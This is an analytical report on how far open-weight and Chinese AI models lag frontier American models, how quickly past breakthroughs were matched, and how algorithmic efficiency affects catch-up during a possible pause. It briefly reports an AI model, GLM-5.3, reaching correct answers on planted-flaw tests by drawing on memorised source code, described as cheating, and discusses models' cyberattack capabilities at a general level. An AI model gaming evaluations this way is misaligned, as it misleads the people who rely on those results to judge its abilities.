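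Even for a single model, the measured lag varies widely with the benchmark. Kimi K3 came first on a leaderboard for building attractive web pages, so it had no lag there. Scaling01 found it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of selected tests. Raschka found it 95 days behind on the Progress Index when its weights came out. Its ECI lag was around five months, and on FrontierMath's hard mathematics problems it still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

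### How a 2.7 percent gap can be several months

Stanford University's AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models' scores at 2.7 percent. Even a difference this small is consistent with a lag of several months, because the percentage compares scores on the same day, while the lag is the time between one model reaching a score and the other matching it. The lag that corresponds to a 2.7 percent difference depends on how fast the frontier's score is rising.

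The ECI can illustrate how a percentage difference in scores relates to time, although Stanford's 2.7 percent figure doesn't come from it. The best closed models scored close to 160 in the spring of 2026, so a 2.7 percent difference would be 4.3 points, which the frontier gains in a little under four months. The percentage also depends on the scale's arbitrary zero point. If Epoch added 100 to every score, the same difference would shrink to 1.7 percent, but the lag would stay the same.

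Saturation can shrink a difference in scores much further. If two models have capabilities of 150 and 158, and the slope in the formula above is 0.2, they would score 50 and 83 percent on a benchmark of difficulty 150, but 98.2 and 99.6 percent on one of difficulty 130. The gap in scores falls from 33 percentage points to 1.4, even though the weaker model is equally far behind in both cases.

This is a reason to be careful with another Mozilla series, an average over leading benchmarks. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* gives the closed models' advantage as 8.04 percentage points in January 2024, 0.5 in August 2024 and nearly zero in February 2025, and credits DeepSeek-R1 with closing the gap. The advantage was back up to 3.3 points by July 2026. Some of these changes may reflect which tests were close to their ceilings at the time.

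### What distorts the figures

Nearly all the measurements leave out models that a company is using internally but hasn't released. For example, according to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before it was announced, though it may not have been quite the same as the announced version. The general public got a similarly capable model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. Raschka counts only publicly available models, so his method would date that level of capability to 9 June, 105 days after Anthropic's employees got access. Scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing at American companies could add another month to the true gap.

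Developers that are behind also have unreleased models. The research firm RedMonk found that the wait between announcing a model and publishing its weights has generally been getting longer, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*. The wait for Meta's Llama 3.1 was 96 days. An estimate that dates a model by the release of its weights will therefore overstate how far behind the developer is, although it correctly dates when everyone else could run the model.

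The slowdowns of late 2026 make this problem worse. When Anthropic holds back general release, as it began to do in November, the best public models stop improving and every follower seems to get closer, regardless of Anthropic's internal progress. Scaling01 suspected in July that Kimi K3 looked so strong partly because American companies already had better models they hadn't released.

Developers can also train a model to do well on well-known tests. Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, probably because developers of open models optimise harder for the public ones. Its figures may therefore understate the gap, though it doesn't estimate by how much. SPAR compared 194 developer-reported scores with independent results for the same model and test, and found the developers' scores were 5 percentage points higher on average. It found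 no significant difference between American and Chinese companies, so this kind of inflation shouldn't change the gap much.

Developers also choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported results on 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30. Scaling01 noticed that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic tasks, and that none tested cyber skills, biology or serious mathematics.

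Private tests avoid some of these problems, but outsiders can't check them. In May 2026 a forum thread titled *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* discussed an evaluation by CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI. One commenter thought the results meant DeepSeek had tuned its model for public benchmarks, but also offered a less charitable reading, that the American government had found American models to be best on tests only it could run. The eight-month estimate in the title deserves less weight than the figures in the table.

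Sparse releases also cause errors in lag estimates. Frontier scores rise in jumps, so a follower's score usually falls between those of two frontier models. Measuring from the stronger model's release date gives a shorter lag than measuring from the weaker one's. For Kimi K3, this choice changed the estimate by nearly a month, so scaling01 gave a range. Fitting smooth trend lines instead gave a lag of 6.1 months.

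The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement, because it grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. A headline on release day therefore shows the lag at its smallest. Epoch's 2026 average avoids this problem because it counts every day equally.

A model's index score can change without any change to the model. In October 2025 Epoch scored the first Kimi K2, released that July, at 134.84. By May 2026 it had raised the score to 140.60, presumably because more test results had come in. GPT-5 stood at 150.00 both times, so the revision cut the measured gap between the two models from about 15 points to about 9. At 14 points a year, that reduction equals about five months of frontier progress.

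Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its Intelligence Index from time to time. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 in July, and its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 53 in September, after the firm had switched to a new version of the index. Comparing the two scores would make Anthropic's models appear to be getting worse. Raschka used the Progress Index to avoid this problem.

The most important limitation for a pause may be that a general score can miss the one skill people are worried about. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the best cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI says its results support no inference about other capabilities. They also don't predict whether open-weight models will soon match the large jumps in cyber skill that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. None of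 the estimates in the table covers biological weapons, so using any of them for that danger is a guess.

Someone who has a model's weights also needs the hardware to run it. Mozilla compared models running in data centres. Tom's Hardware reports that the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top of Mozilla's chart, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. Epoch estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year. The shorter lags in the table apply to a rival company with its own data centre, but the lag is longer for a criminal with one computer.

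### Narrowing or widening in late 2026

Several measures suggest that followers were getting closer. AISI measured a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. By Raschka's count, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when its weights came out in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. The gap hasn't narrowed steadily, though, since Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024.

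The gap on the Intelligence Index also narrowed. The best open-weight models were 6 points behind on 30 April, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), and Kimi K3 was 3 points behind in July.

On Epoch's general index, by contrast, the average lag of open-weight models grew from three months to four, which Epoch describes as slightly larger. This is weak evidence that the gap widened, because four months is well within the uncertainty of the earlier estimate and Epoch had changed how it calculated the average. Scaling01's trend lines are stronger evidence, if the trends last. They show Anthropic gaining 25 ECI points a year, or 18 without Mythos Preview, compared with 16 for Z.ai and 14 for Moonshot. At those rates, Chinese models would never catch up. But the same analyst's trend lines on the Intelligence Index show Chinese models overtaking American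 ones in late 2027.

Results available by November partly tested these forecasts. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above Claude Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, and scaling01 had put Fable 5 within about a point of Mythos Preview on Epoch's ECI. Moonshot had therefore passed roughly Mythos Preview's level seven weeks earlier than its ECI trend implied. But the two indexes use different tests, and Kimi K3 had already looked stronger on the Progress Index than on the ECI, so the forecast may still prove right on the ECI.

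Judging by the general scores of released models, the gap seems to have narrowed in the second half of 2026, perhaps by about a month. That estimate rests mostly on two Moonshot releases, and the same pattern would appear if American developers had released models more slowly. It is unclear whether the gap in cyber skills narrowed or widened. Epoch's October figure is at the upper end of AISI's July range, but it comes from a different set of tests and a newer model.

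## How long earlier breakthroughs took to be matched

Average lags don't show how followers catch up, but histories of particular breakthroughs include details such as who caught up first, what it cost and how much they learned from the leader. These details matter because a pause would remove some of the help followers get from the leader, but not all of it.

### GPT-3

In May 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, or weights. The main novelty was that OpenAI had made a familiar kind of model much larger, and the result was useful for a wide range of tasks. In a 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier examined what other developers did next, using case studies of nine models and interviews or emails with about 30 experts.

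DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, within seven months. It didn't publish the Gopher paper until December 2021, so for a year outsiders couldn't have known that anyone had passed GPT-3. Meta took 23 months to produce OPT-175B, the first successful attempt to copy GPT-3. OPT-175B was about 2 percent less accurate than GPT-3 on average across 14 benchmarks. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, also tried to copy GPT-3 but hadn't succeeded by the time of the study.

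DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computers, but in Cottier's view they did not know that a model as large as GPT-3 would be worth building until it succeeded. Meta and EleutherAI made more use of the technical details that OpenAI had published. For example, Cottier estimates that knowing all the training settings of a model like GPT-3 saves about 8 percent of the computing cost of copying it. The lack of ready-made training software delayed Meta by about two weeks and EleutherAI by about two months.

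Computing power was the biggest obstacle, followed by expertise. Cottier estimated that the computing for GPT-3 cost $49 million, including experiments and failed attempts, though the figure could be anywhere from $15 million to $130 million. The estimate for OPT-175B, Meta's copy two years later, was $6 million, roughly an eighth as much. Meta paid less partly because it used newer chips, which were up to six times as efficient.

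Cottier also estimated what would have happened if OpenAI had kept GPT-3 and the research behind it secret. His best guess was that another developer would have made the same discovery within six months, with a 90 percent interval of one to 18 months. The estimate rests on his judgement, but it suggests that secrecy alone would have kept OpenAI ahead for only a limited time.

### GPT-4

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it was far ahead of other models, and OpenAI disclosed very little about how it was built. The first open-weight model to match it, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, came out 16 months later, in July 2024. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports a similar delay on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. Llama took more than a year to match GPT-4 there, even counting from June 2023, the date of the oldest version of GPT-4 that could be tested.

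*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) rates Llama less highly. It combines four benchmarks from that period into one score. Llama 3.1 405B scored 86, compared with 95.5 for GPT-4o, OpenAI's newer version of GPT-4. The Chinese company DeepSeek reached 94.1 with its V3 model in December 2024. By this measure, open-weight developers took until the end of 2024 to match the best models of the GPT-4 generation.

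OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute, but another Chinese model gives an idea of the scale involved. Cloutier and colleagues report that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B came close to GPT-4o with 72 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens of training text (a token is a word or part of one). A common rule of thumb multiplies parameters by tokens and then by six:

6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

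That is 78 times Cottier's minimum computing for a "GPT-3-like" model. Copying GPT-3 had already been too expensive for nearly everyone outside large companies, and getting close to the GPT-4 generation took far more computing.

The 16 months also leave out the time when only OpenAI had GPT-4. According to Cloutier and colleagues, the model finished training 218 days before its release. Llama 3.1 405B matched it nearly two years after GPT-4's training ended.

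### o1

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used reasoning model. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, and developers train it to do so mainly with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months after o1-preview.

The breakthrough in reasoning models took four months, eight and a half months or more than eleven months to match, depending on the test. Raschka's 130-day lag for R1 goes back to the day o1-preview was released, so R1 had fully caught up with that model on the Progress Index. Cloutier and colleagues found that R1 was 12.1 points behind on their benchmarks for reasoning models, a gap that an updated R1 closed in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview. On WeirdML, neither version of R1 caught up with o1, and after 11 months no other open-weight model had done so either.

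OpenAI kept o1's full reasoning hidden from users, but the general idea behind the model wasn't secret. OpenAI had published research on rewarding a model for each correct step of its reasoning. Cloutier and colleagues write that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing on improving answers by letting a model compute for longer. DeepSeek also had a strong general model, V3, to start from. It made R1 by training V3 further, so it could skip pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text.

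### The cyber skills of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, describe it as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without help. An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders, so most rivals had no outputs to study.

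OpenAI matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview almost immediately. On the day Anthropic announced the model, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) cited a source who said that OpenAI was already finalizing a similar one. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month, and sceptics quoted in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) pointed out that it did as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. OpenAI can't have copied such a model in a few weeks, so the two companies must have been developing the same capability in parallel.

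Open-weight models took longer. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that in July the American and British government testers gave Kimi K3 an overall score of 32.2 percent for cyberattack skills, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models. Three weeks later, on 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had trained the model on cyber tasks in controlled environments and held back the weights for two weeks of safety work. The weights came out a little under five months after Anthropic's announcement.

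Z.ai built GLM-5.3 without pretraining a new model. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that it has the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2, released in June, and that Z.ai credits all the improvement to further training. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4 of 100 tasks and GLM-5.2 at none on one of Anthropic's internal tests, in which a model must take control of a running program.

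The best evidence of a match comes from a test on flaws in the Chrome browser. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2 percent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7 percent). If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.3 percentage points, so a difference of 1.5 points could easily be chance. Anthropic, which ran the test, has a commercial interest in making open-weight competitors look dangerous. But Lambert, who generally defends open models and thinks people exaggerated the danger, agreed in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 crossed the threshold set by Mythos Preview. He added that he isn't a cyber expert.

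Other results suggest a less complete match. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. Irregular also gave GLM-5.3 open-source code with flaws planted in it. In about 80 percent of the successful runs the firm examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). It may do worse on code it has never seen. Irregular has observed the same behavior in closed models, though, so this doesn't necessarily put GLM-5.3 further behind them.

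Some of what Anthropic showed in April may not have been new. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes two studies in which small open models reproduced most of the vulnerability analyses Anthropic had presented. But analysing a flaw is only part of an attack, and AISI had found that Mythos Preview could also build the exploits and take over whole networks.

GLM-5.3 matched the April frontier, but the frontier has since advanced. By December, AISI had built a better-defended simulated network with no deliberately planted way in, and GPT-6 Astra broke into it in every completed run.

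### Why some matches took months and others took years

| Breakthrough | Follower | Time to match | Training | How complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | DeepMind's Gopher | 7 months | New large model | Better than GPT-3 |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Meta's OPT-175B | 23 months | New large model, about $6 million of computing in all | About 2 percent less accurate |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 16 months | New large model | Level with GPT-4, behind GPT-4o |
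| o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 months | Further training of an existing model | Level on one index, behind on two other measures |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | Updated DeepSeek-R1 | 8.5 months | Further training of an existing model | Level on one measure, still behind on WeirdML |
| Mythos Preview's cyber skills, April 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Less than a month | Undisclosed | Level on several benchmarks |
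| Mythos Preview's cyber skills, April 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Just under 5 months | Further training of an existing model | Level at building browser exploits, less certain elsewhere |

The time followers took to match a breakthrough varied most clearly with the training required. Those that had to pretrain a large new model took between seven months and nearly two years. DeepSeek and Z.ai already had suitable models and took four or five months to produce something comparable, at least on some tests. A national ban on large training runs might therefore protect a lead less than its supporters expect, because rivals could still match some important advances by improving models they already have.

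This comparison is less reliable than it looks because the quick matches are also the recent ones, and followers now have more money, better chips and more experience. Cloutier and colleagues claim that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era of AI, but the figures in their article only roughly support this. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview. In the current era, in which models carry out long tasks on their own, they took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to pass GPT-5.2. Only the 4.8-month figure is close to half of 8.5, and three eras are very few to extrapolate from anyway.

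Published details save a follower time only if it has the computers and staff to use them. OpenAI described GPT-3 in detail, yet Meta needed almost two years to copy it, mostly because of the expense and a shortage of experienced people. Anthropic published much less about Mythos Preview, but OpenAI matched it within weeks.

Access to the leader's outputs doesn't explain the differences either. Developers took longer to match GPT-3 and GPT-4, which anyone could pay to use, than o1, whose reasoning OpenAI hid, or Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted. Outputs may still help followers. Even if Z.ai never had access to Mythos Preview, it could have learned from other strong models on sale in the summer of 2026.

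Seeing that something works can help other developers, as it helped DeepMind after GPT-3. A developer already pursuing the same idea gains much less, and OpenAI was evidently in that position in April 2026. Cottier found little sign of such parallel discovery around GPT-3. It may be more common now that several companies are close to the frontier and use similar methods, which is another reason a pause by one company would do little to slow the others.

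### The year after GPT-4

GPT-4, released in March 2023, led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, longer than any model since. The second-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). OpenAI was still releasing models, but Cloutier and colleagues explain that it designed GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4, not smarter. GPT-4's lead is therefore the nearest thing to a natural experiment on a leader that stops advancing, because rivals had an almost fixed level of capability to match.

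Anthropic was the first to pass GPT-4, with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. The Decoder reports that the lead has since changed hands 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. Despite its resources, Google did not take first place during the year GPT-4 led. The French company Mistral gained some ground with an open-weight model in December 2023. Meta was much further behind, and its Llama 2, released in summer 2023, scored 39.9 on Cloutier and colleagues' composite, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model weaker than GPT-4, scored 75.7. No Chinese model passed GPT-4 on the ECI until May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release.

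These dates lend some support to the Future of Life Institute's claim that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. Six months after GPT-4's release, nobody had passed it on the ECI, and the first Chinese model to do so came eight months after that. A pause of a year and a half would have been long enough for other developers to catch up. By then Anthropic, at least one Chinese developer and Meta had all reached GPT-4's level, and anyone could download Meta's model.

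The dates don't establish whether followers move faster or slower when the leader stops improving. Followers took longer to match GPT-4 than to match later models, but GPT-4 also started with an unusually large lead. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the followers' rates of progress before and after the leader stopped improving, and few followers had models strong enough in early 2023 to make that comparison useful.

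There are other reasons not to rely heavily on this episode. It is a single case, and the first company to catch up, Anthropic, was a well-funded American developer with access to the best chips. Anthropic also had a strong reputation for caution, so its rise is weak evidence of what a less careful developer would have done. Chinese developers now have much more experience than in 2023, and they are several months behind instead of more than a year.

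OpenAI kept working on reasoning while its public scores barely moved, and it released o1-preview only seven weeks after Llama 3.1 405B. Its flat scores in 2023 look the same as a paused company's would, but it was preparing its next lead throughout.

### What changes when the leader really stops

In all of these cases, the leading companies kept building, selling and publishing, so followers always had new models to test, new papers to read and new products to imitate. The cases therefore don't show how fast followers would move if the leaders stopped releasing new work. Followers would still have everything released before the pause, so they could probably reach the existing frontier in about the usual time. To go further, they would have to make their own discoveries.

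There is little evidence of how well Chinese developers would do at leading AI development. Epoch AI reports that every model to lead its Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese companies may be better at following than at leading, or they may only have had less computing power and American competitors that never paused long enough to be overtaken.

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI released o1-preview. That gap doesn't show what would have happened if OpenAI had paused for six months and released o1-preview in March 2025 instead. The underlying ideas were already in circulation, so DeepSeek might have released R1 in January anyway as the first strong reasoning model, giving China the lead. Or DeepSeek might have needed to see o1 before committing to the approach, in which case the pause would have delayed both companies by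 about the same amount.

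## Catching up through better algorithms and more computing power

A follower that has to train a large new model, as Meta did to match GPT-4, can catch up by obtaining more chips or finding methods that need fewer of them. Two short formulas give the time this takes, but the results are uncertain because published estimates of how fast the methods improve differ by a factor of 20.

### Effective compute

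If a new method lets a developer reach a given capability with a third of the training compute, one chip is as useful as three were before. Researchers therefore multiply physical compute by the efficiency of the algorithms and data, and call the product effective compute.

Suppose a leader has *R* times as much compute as a follower, both use equally good methods, and effective compute grows *g*-fold a year on both sides. The leader stood where the follower stands now when its own effective compute was *R* times smaller, so

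lag in years = ln(*R*) / ln(*g*)

For the United States and China, *R* is about 16, the ratio of computing power that 80,000 Hours reports. If *g* is 15, with a factor of 5 from more computing power and a factor of 3 from better algorithms, the lag is ln(16) / ln(15) years, or about 12 months. The factor of 5 is a round number. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that compute budgets for notable models have grown 4.1-fold a year, which would make the lag 13 months.

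During a pause the leader's effective compute stops growing. If the follower can't get more chips either, only better methods can close the gap. Where efficiency improves *a*-fold a year,

catch-up time in years = ln(*R*) / ln(*a*)

If the follower's computing power also grows, *a* must be multiplied by that growth. The table below applies this to a 16-fold ratio. The efficiency gains come from published estimates, but the growth rates for computing power are assumptions.

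| Yearly efficiency gain | Follower's compute stays fixed | Follower's compute doubles each year | Follower's compute grows fivefold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 30 months | 19 months | 12 months |
| 6-fold | 19 months | 13 months | 10 months |
| 16-fold | 12 months | 10 months | 8 months |
| 60-fold | 8 months | 7 months | 6 months |

The faster algorithms improve, the less a follower gains from adding chips. If efficiency triples each year, a follower that can't add chips takes a year and a half longer to catch up than one whose supply grows fivefold each year. If efficiency improves 60-fold each year, the difference is about two months.

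The measured Chinese lag is about half of what the lag formula predicts. 80,000 Hours puts it at six and a half months on tests, and cites researchers who would expect 13 months from computing power alone. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, a lag of six and a half months corresponds to a roughly fourfold difference in effective compute. Chinese developers therefore seem to get about four times as much out of their chips as the formula assumes. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, attributes this to distillation.

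Starting from a ratio of 4 instead of 16 halves every time in the table. With fixed compute, the follower would then need 15 months at a threefold yearly gain and nine months at a sixfold one. The 16-fold and 60-fold estimates already include some benefit from distillation, so halving the times based on them would count that benefit twice.

### How fast efficiency improves

The best-known estimate, from 2024, is by Anson Ho and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI. They analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about three each year. This became a standard figure, and Amodei's guess of a factor of four is close to it.

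The method assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time, a weakness Ho has since acknowledged in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could distort the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

In December 2025 Ho and other colleagues published a higher figure in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They took three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe at several sizes, and measured how much capability extra compute adds when nothing else changes. They attributed any frontier progress that compute couldn't explain to better methods. This progress was equivalent to increasing compute about sixfold a year. But the calculation depends on only 12 Llama models. The Llama 2 family alone gives a fourfold gain and the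 Llama 3.1 family a 20-fold one, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50.

In the same analysis, the frontier had been gaining 0.55 units of capability a year on the paper's scale, and better algorithms alone would add about 0.3. So a country that stopped increasing its training compute but let research continue might still see its best models improve at a little over half their usual speed. The 0.3 is again very uncertain and could be anything from 0.1 to 0.5.

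In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguishes progress at the frontier from catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed for an existing capability falls. Someone planning a pause needs to know the rate of catch-up progress. Scher expects it to be faster than frontier progress in some ways, because followers benefit from the leaders' work.

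Scher divided the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index into score levels and, for each level, drew a line through the models that set a new low for the training compute needed to reach it. The median slope was a 16-fold drop in required compute a year. An average weighted toward the levels with better data was about 60-fold. As a check, Scher compared two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train and did better on tests. That is equivalent to a drop of roughly 40-fold a year.

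These results vary widely by score level, with a twofold gain at one level and a nearly 30,000-fold gain at another. A commenter suspected that two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, caused the high figures. Scher reran the analysis without them, which lowered the weighted average from about 60 to 44 and left the median at 16.

Other objections are harder to answer. The newer models in the data are more likely to be tuned to well-known tests, and more of them are reasoning models, which need less computing power to train to a given score but more to run. Scher's overall guess is a 20-fold gain, not far from the 13-fold gain implied by the commenter's own forecast for one score level.

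Small samples can produce absurd estimates of how fast algorithms improve. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that gain were repeated every month, efficiency would rise 244 million-fold in a year. Epoch gets a much lower estimate, two- to fivefold a year, by comparing two models released five years apart. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on a standard test of general knowledge.

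The next table shows what the uncertainty means for a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute and no way to get more.

| Estimate | Yearly efficiency gain | Range | Catch-up time across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 8 months to nearly 7 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 9 months to never |
| Epoch AI, overall guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 9 months to 4 years |
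| Scher, overall guess | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 6 months to 4 years |

The estimates differ partly because the researchers counted different things. The 2024 estimate covers only pretraining, so it excludes the large gains that reasoning models made through later training. The December 2025 estimate excludes models known to be distilled, while Scher includes them because followers will keep distilling.

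A follower trying to reach a paused frontier is catching up, so Scher's question is the right one. But in a long pause, followers could no longer draw on new models and methods from the leaders, so 16-fold or 60-fold would probably be too high. Epoch's tenfold seems a reasonable middle figure, and it gives a catch-up time of 14 months.

### Why large developers gain more

These rates are hard to reconcile with how little language models seem to have changed. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, and the two models have fairly similar designs. If the compute needed for a given result fell tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3's developers would have needed about a millionth of the compute that OpenAI's 2019 methods would have required for the same result.

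Better training data may explain part of the difference. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares improvements in model design between GPT-2 and OLMo-2, a much newer open model, with improvements in public data sets over a similar period. Developers used to train on web pages linked on Reddit. They now filter text from the whole internet, using software that predicts which pages will improve a model. Patel and Han's small experiments could be read as showing that most of the progress from 2019 to 2024 came from data, though they call that reading naive.

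Another explanation is that some methods help only in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models at a range of sizes, using both the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and the LSTM, the design it replaced. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Removing the refinements made to transformers since 2017 had little effect on how performance improved with scale.

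These results imply a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012 when extrapolated to the large training runs of 2023. The switch to transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data account for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. In very small training runs, the total gain may have been only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

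If this is right, the yearly gain *a* can't be the same for every follower. A university or criminal group that can only afford small training runs would benefit much less from new methods than the catch-up formula suggests. The leading Chinese developers can afford much larger runs, though. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about 300 times the largest scale in that extrapolation.

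Limits on compute would also affect the leaders' research. Some of the best methods look unimpressive in small experiments, and some methods that look good there fail at full scale. Gundlach and colleagues therefore think a ceiling on compute, whatever its cause, could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

The study's exact numbers are less certain than the general pattern. The largest models in its experiments had 29 million parameters, and the results depend on extrapolating across several orders of magnitude. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress since.

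### When the leaders decline to go further

A gain in efficiency lets more developers afford a given capability, which the researchers Pilz, Heim and Brown call the access effect. It also lets a developer build a better model for the same money, which they call the performance effect. Large developers benefit most from the performance effect. By the time others can afford to match a frontier model, the leaders have usually built a better one.

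A sixfold gain that everyone uses multiplies both sides' effective compute by six and leaves the ratio between them at 16. If the leaders stop training larger or better models, they give up the performance effect, but the access effect continues. Suppose the paused frontier model cost $1 billion in computing. At a sixfold yearly gain, matching it would cost about $167 million after one year, $28 million after two and $4.6 million after three.

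The price would fall in much the same way without a pause, but the leaders would keep advancing. A developer with a sixth of the leader's compute would normally stay about eight months behind, assuming 15-fold growth a year for both. If the leader pauses, this developer catches up after a year even if it never buys another chip.

Leaders that pause can still benefit from better algorithms later. A pause might stop large training runs but leave the leaders their chips and their access to published methods. If better algorithms multiply effective compute by six each year, a follower with a sixteenth of a leader's compute and no new chips could match the leader's pre-pause level after 19 months. If the leader then resumes with the same methods, its next full-sized run will again have 16 times the follower's effective compute. The follower stays level only until that run finishes, perhaps a few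 months later.

This is more reassuring for a long competition than for a race to one decisive capability, which a lead of a few months could be enough to win. It also requires the leader to know what the follower has discovered. And the leader's abrupt return would be a version of the sudden jump that Belrose feared from accumulated hardware.

### Inventing and copying with a tenth of the compute

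The calculations so far have assumed that both sides have equally good methods. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho asks whether developers with little compute can have better methods than the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined. To make up for a gap this large, a follower needs advantages that the leader doesn't share, since a method that helps both equally leaves the gap unchanged.

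Developers who are behind could catch up by inventing better methods. Scarce computing power gives Chinese developers a reason to look for them, and Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, listed several results in testimony to Congress. DeepSeek developed a method that reduces the computation a model needs to relate parts of a long text to each other, and Z.ai adopted it. Moonshot found another way to handle very long texts with less computation. Chinese companies also work hard on storing weights with less precision, which makes models cheaper to run.

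But research takes compute. Epoch AI finds that AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, not on training the models they release. The richest companies can also pay researchers more. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Modern language models, the laws that predict how they improve with scale, and reasoning models all came from OpenAI or Google. Ho therefore expects the companies with the most compute to discover new methods faster than the others.

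AI Futures Project similarly argued that even two to four times as much human talent would barely help China. It based this on a model of an extreme case, in which AI gave a company a thousand times as many top researchers but no additional compute, and progress sped up only 25-fold. This may understate the value of talent. If speed rises as a fixed power of the number of researchers (an assumption), the same figures imply that four times as many researchers would make progress nearly twice as fast. It is also uncertain whether China has such a talent advantage, because American companies recruit from all over the world.

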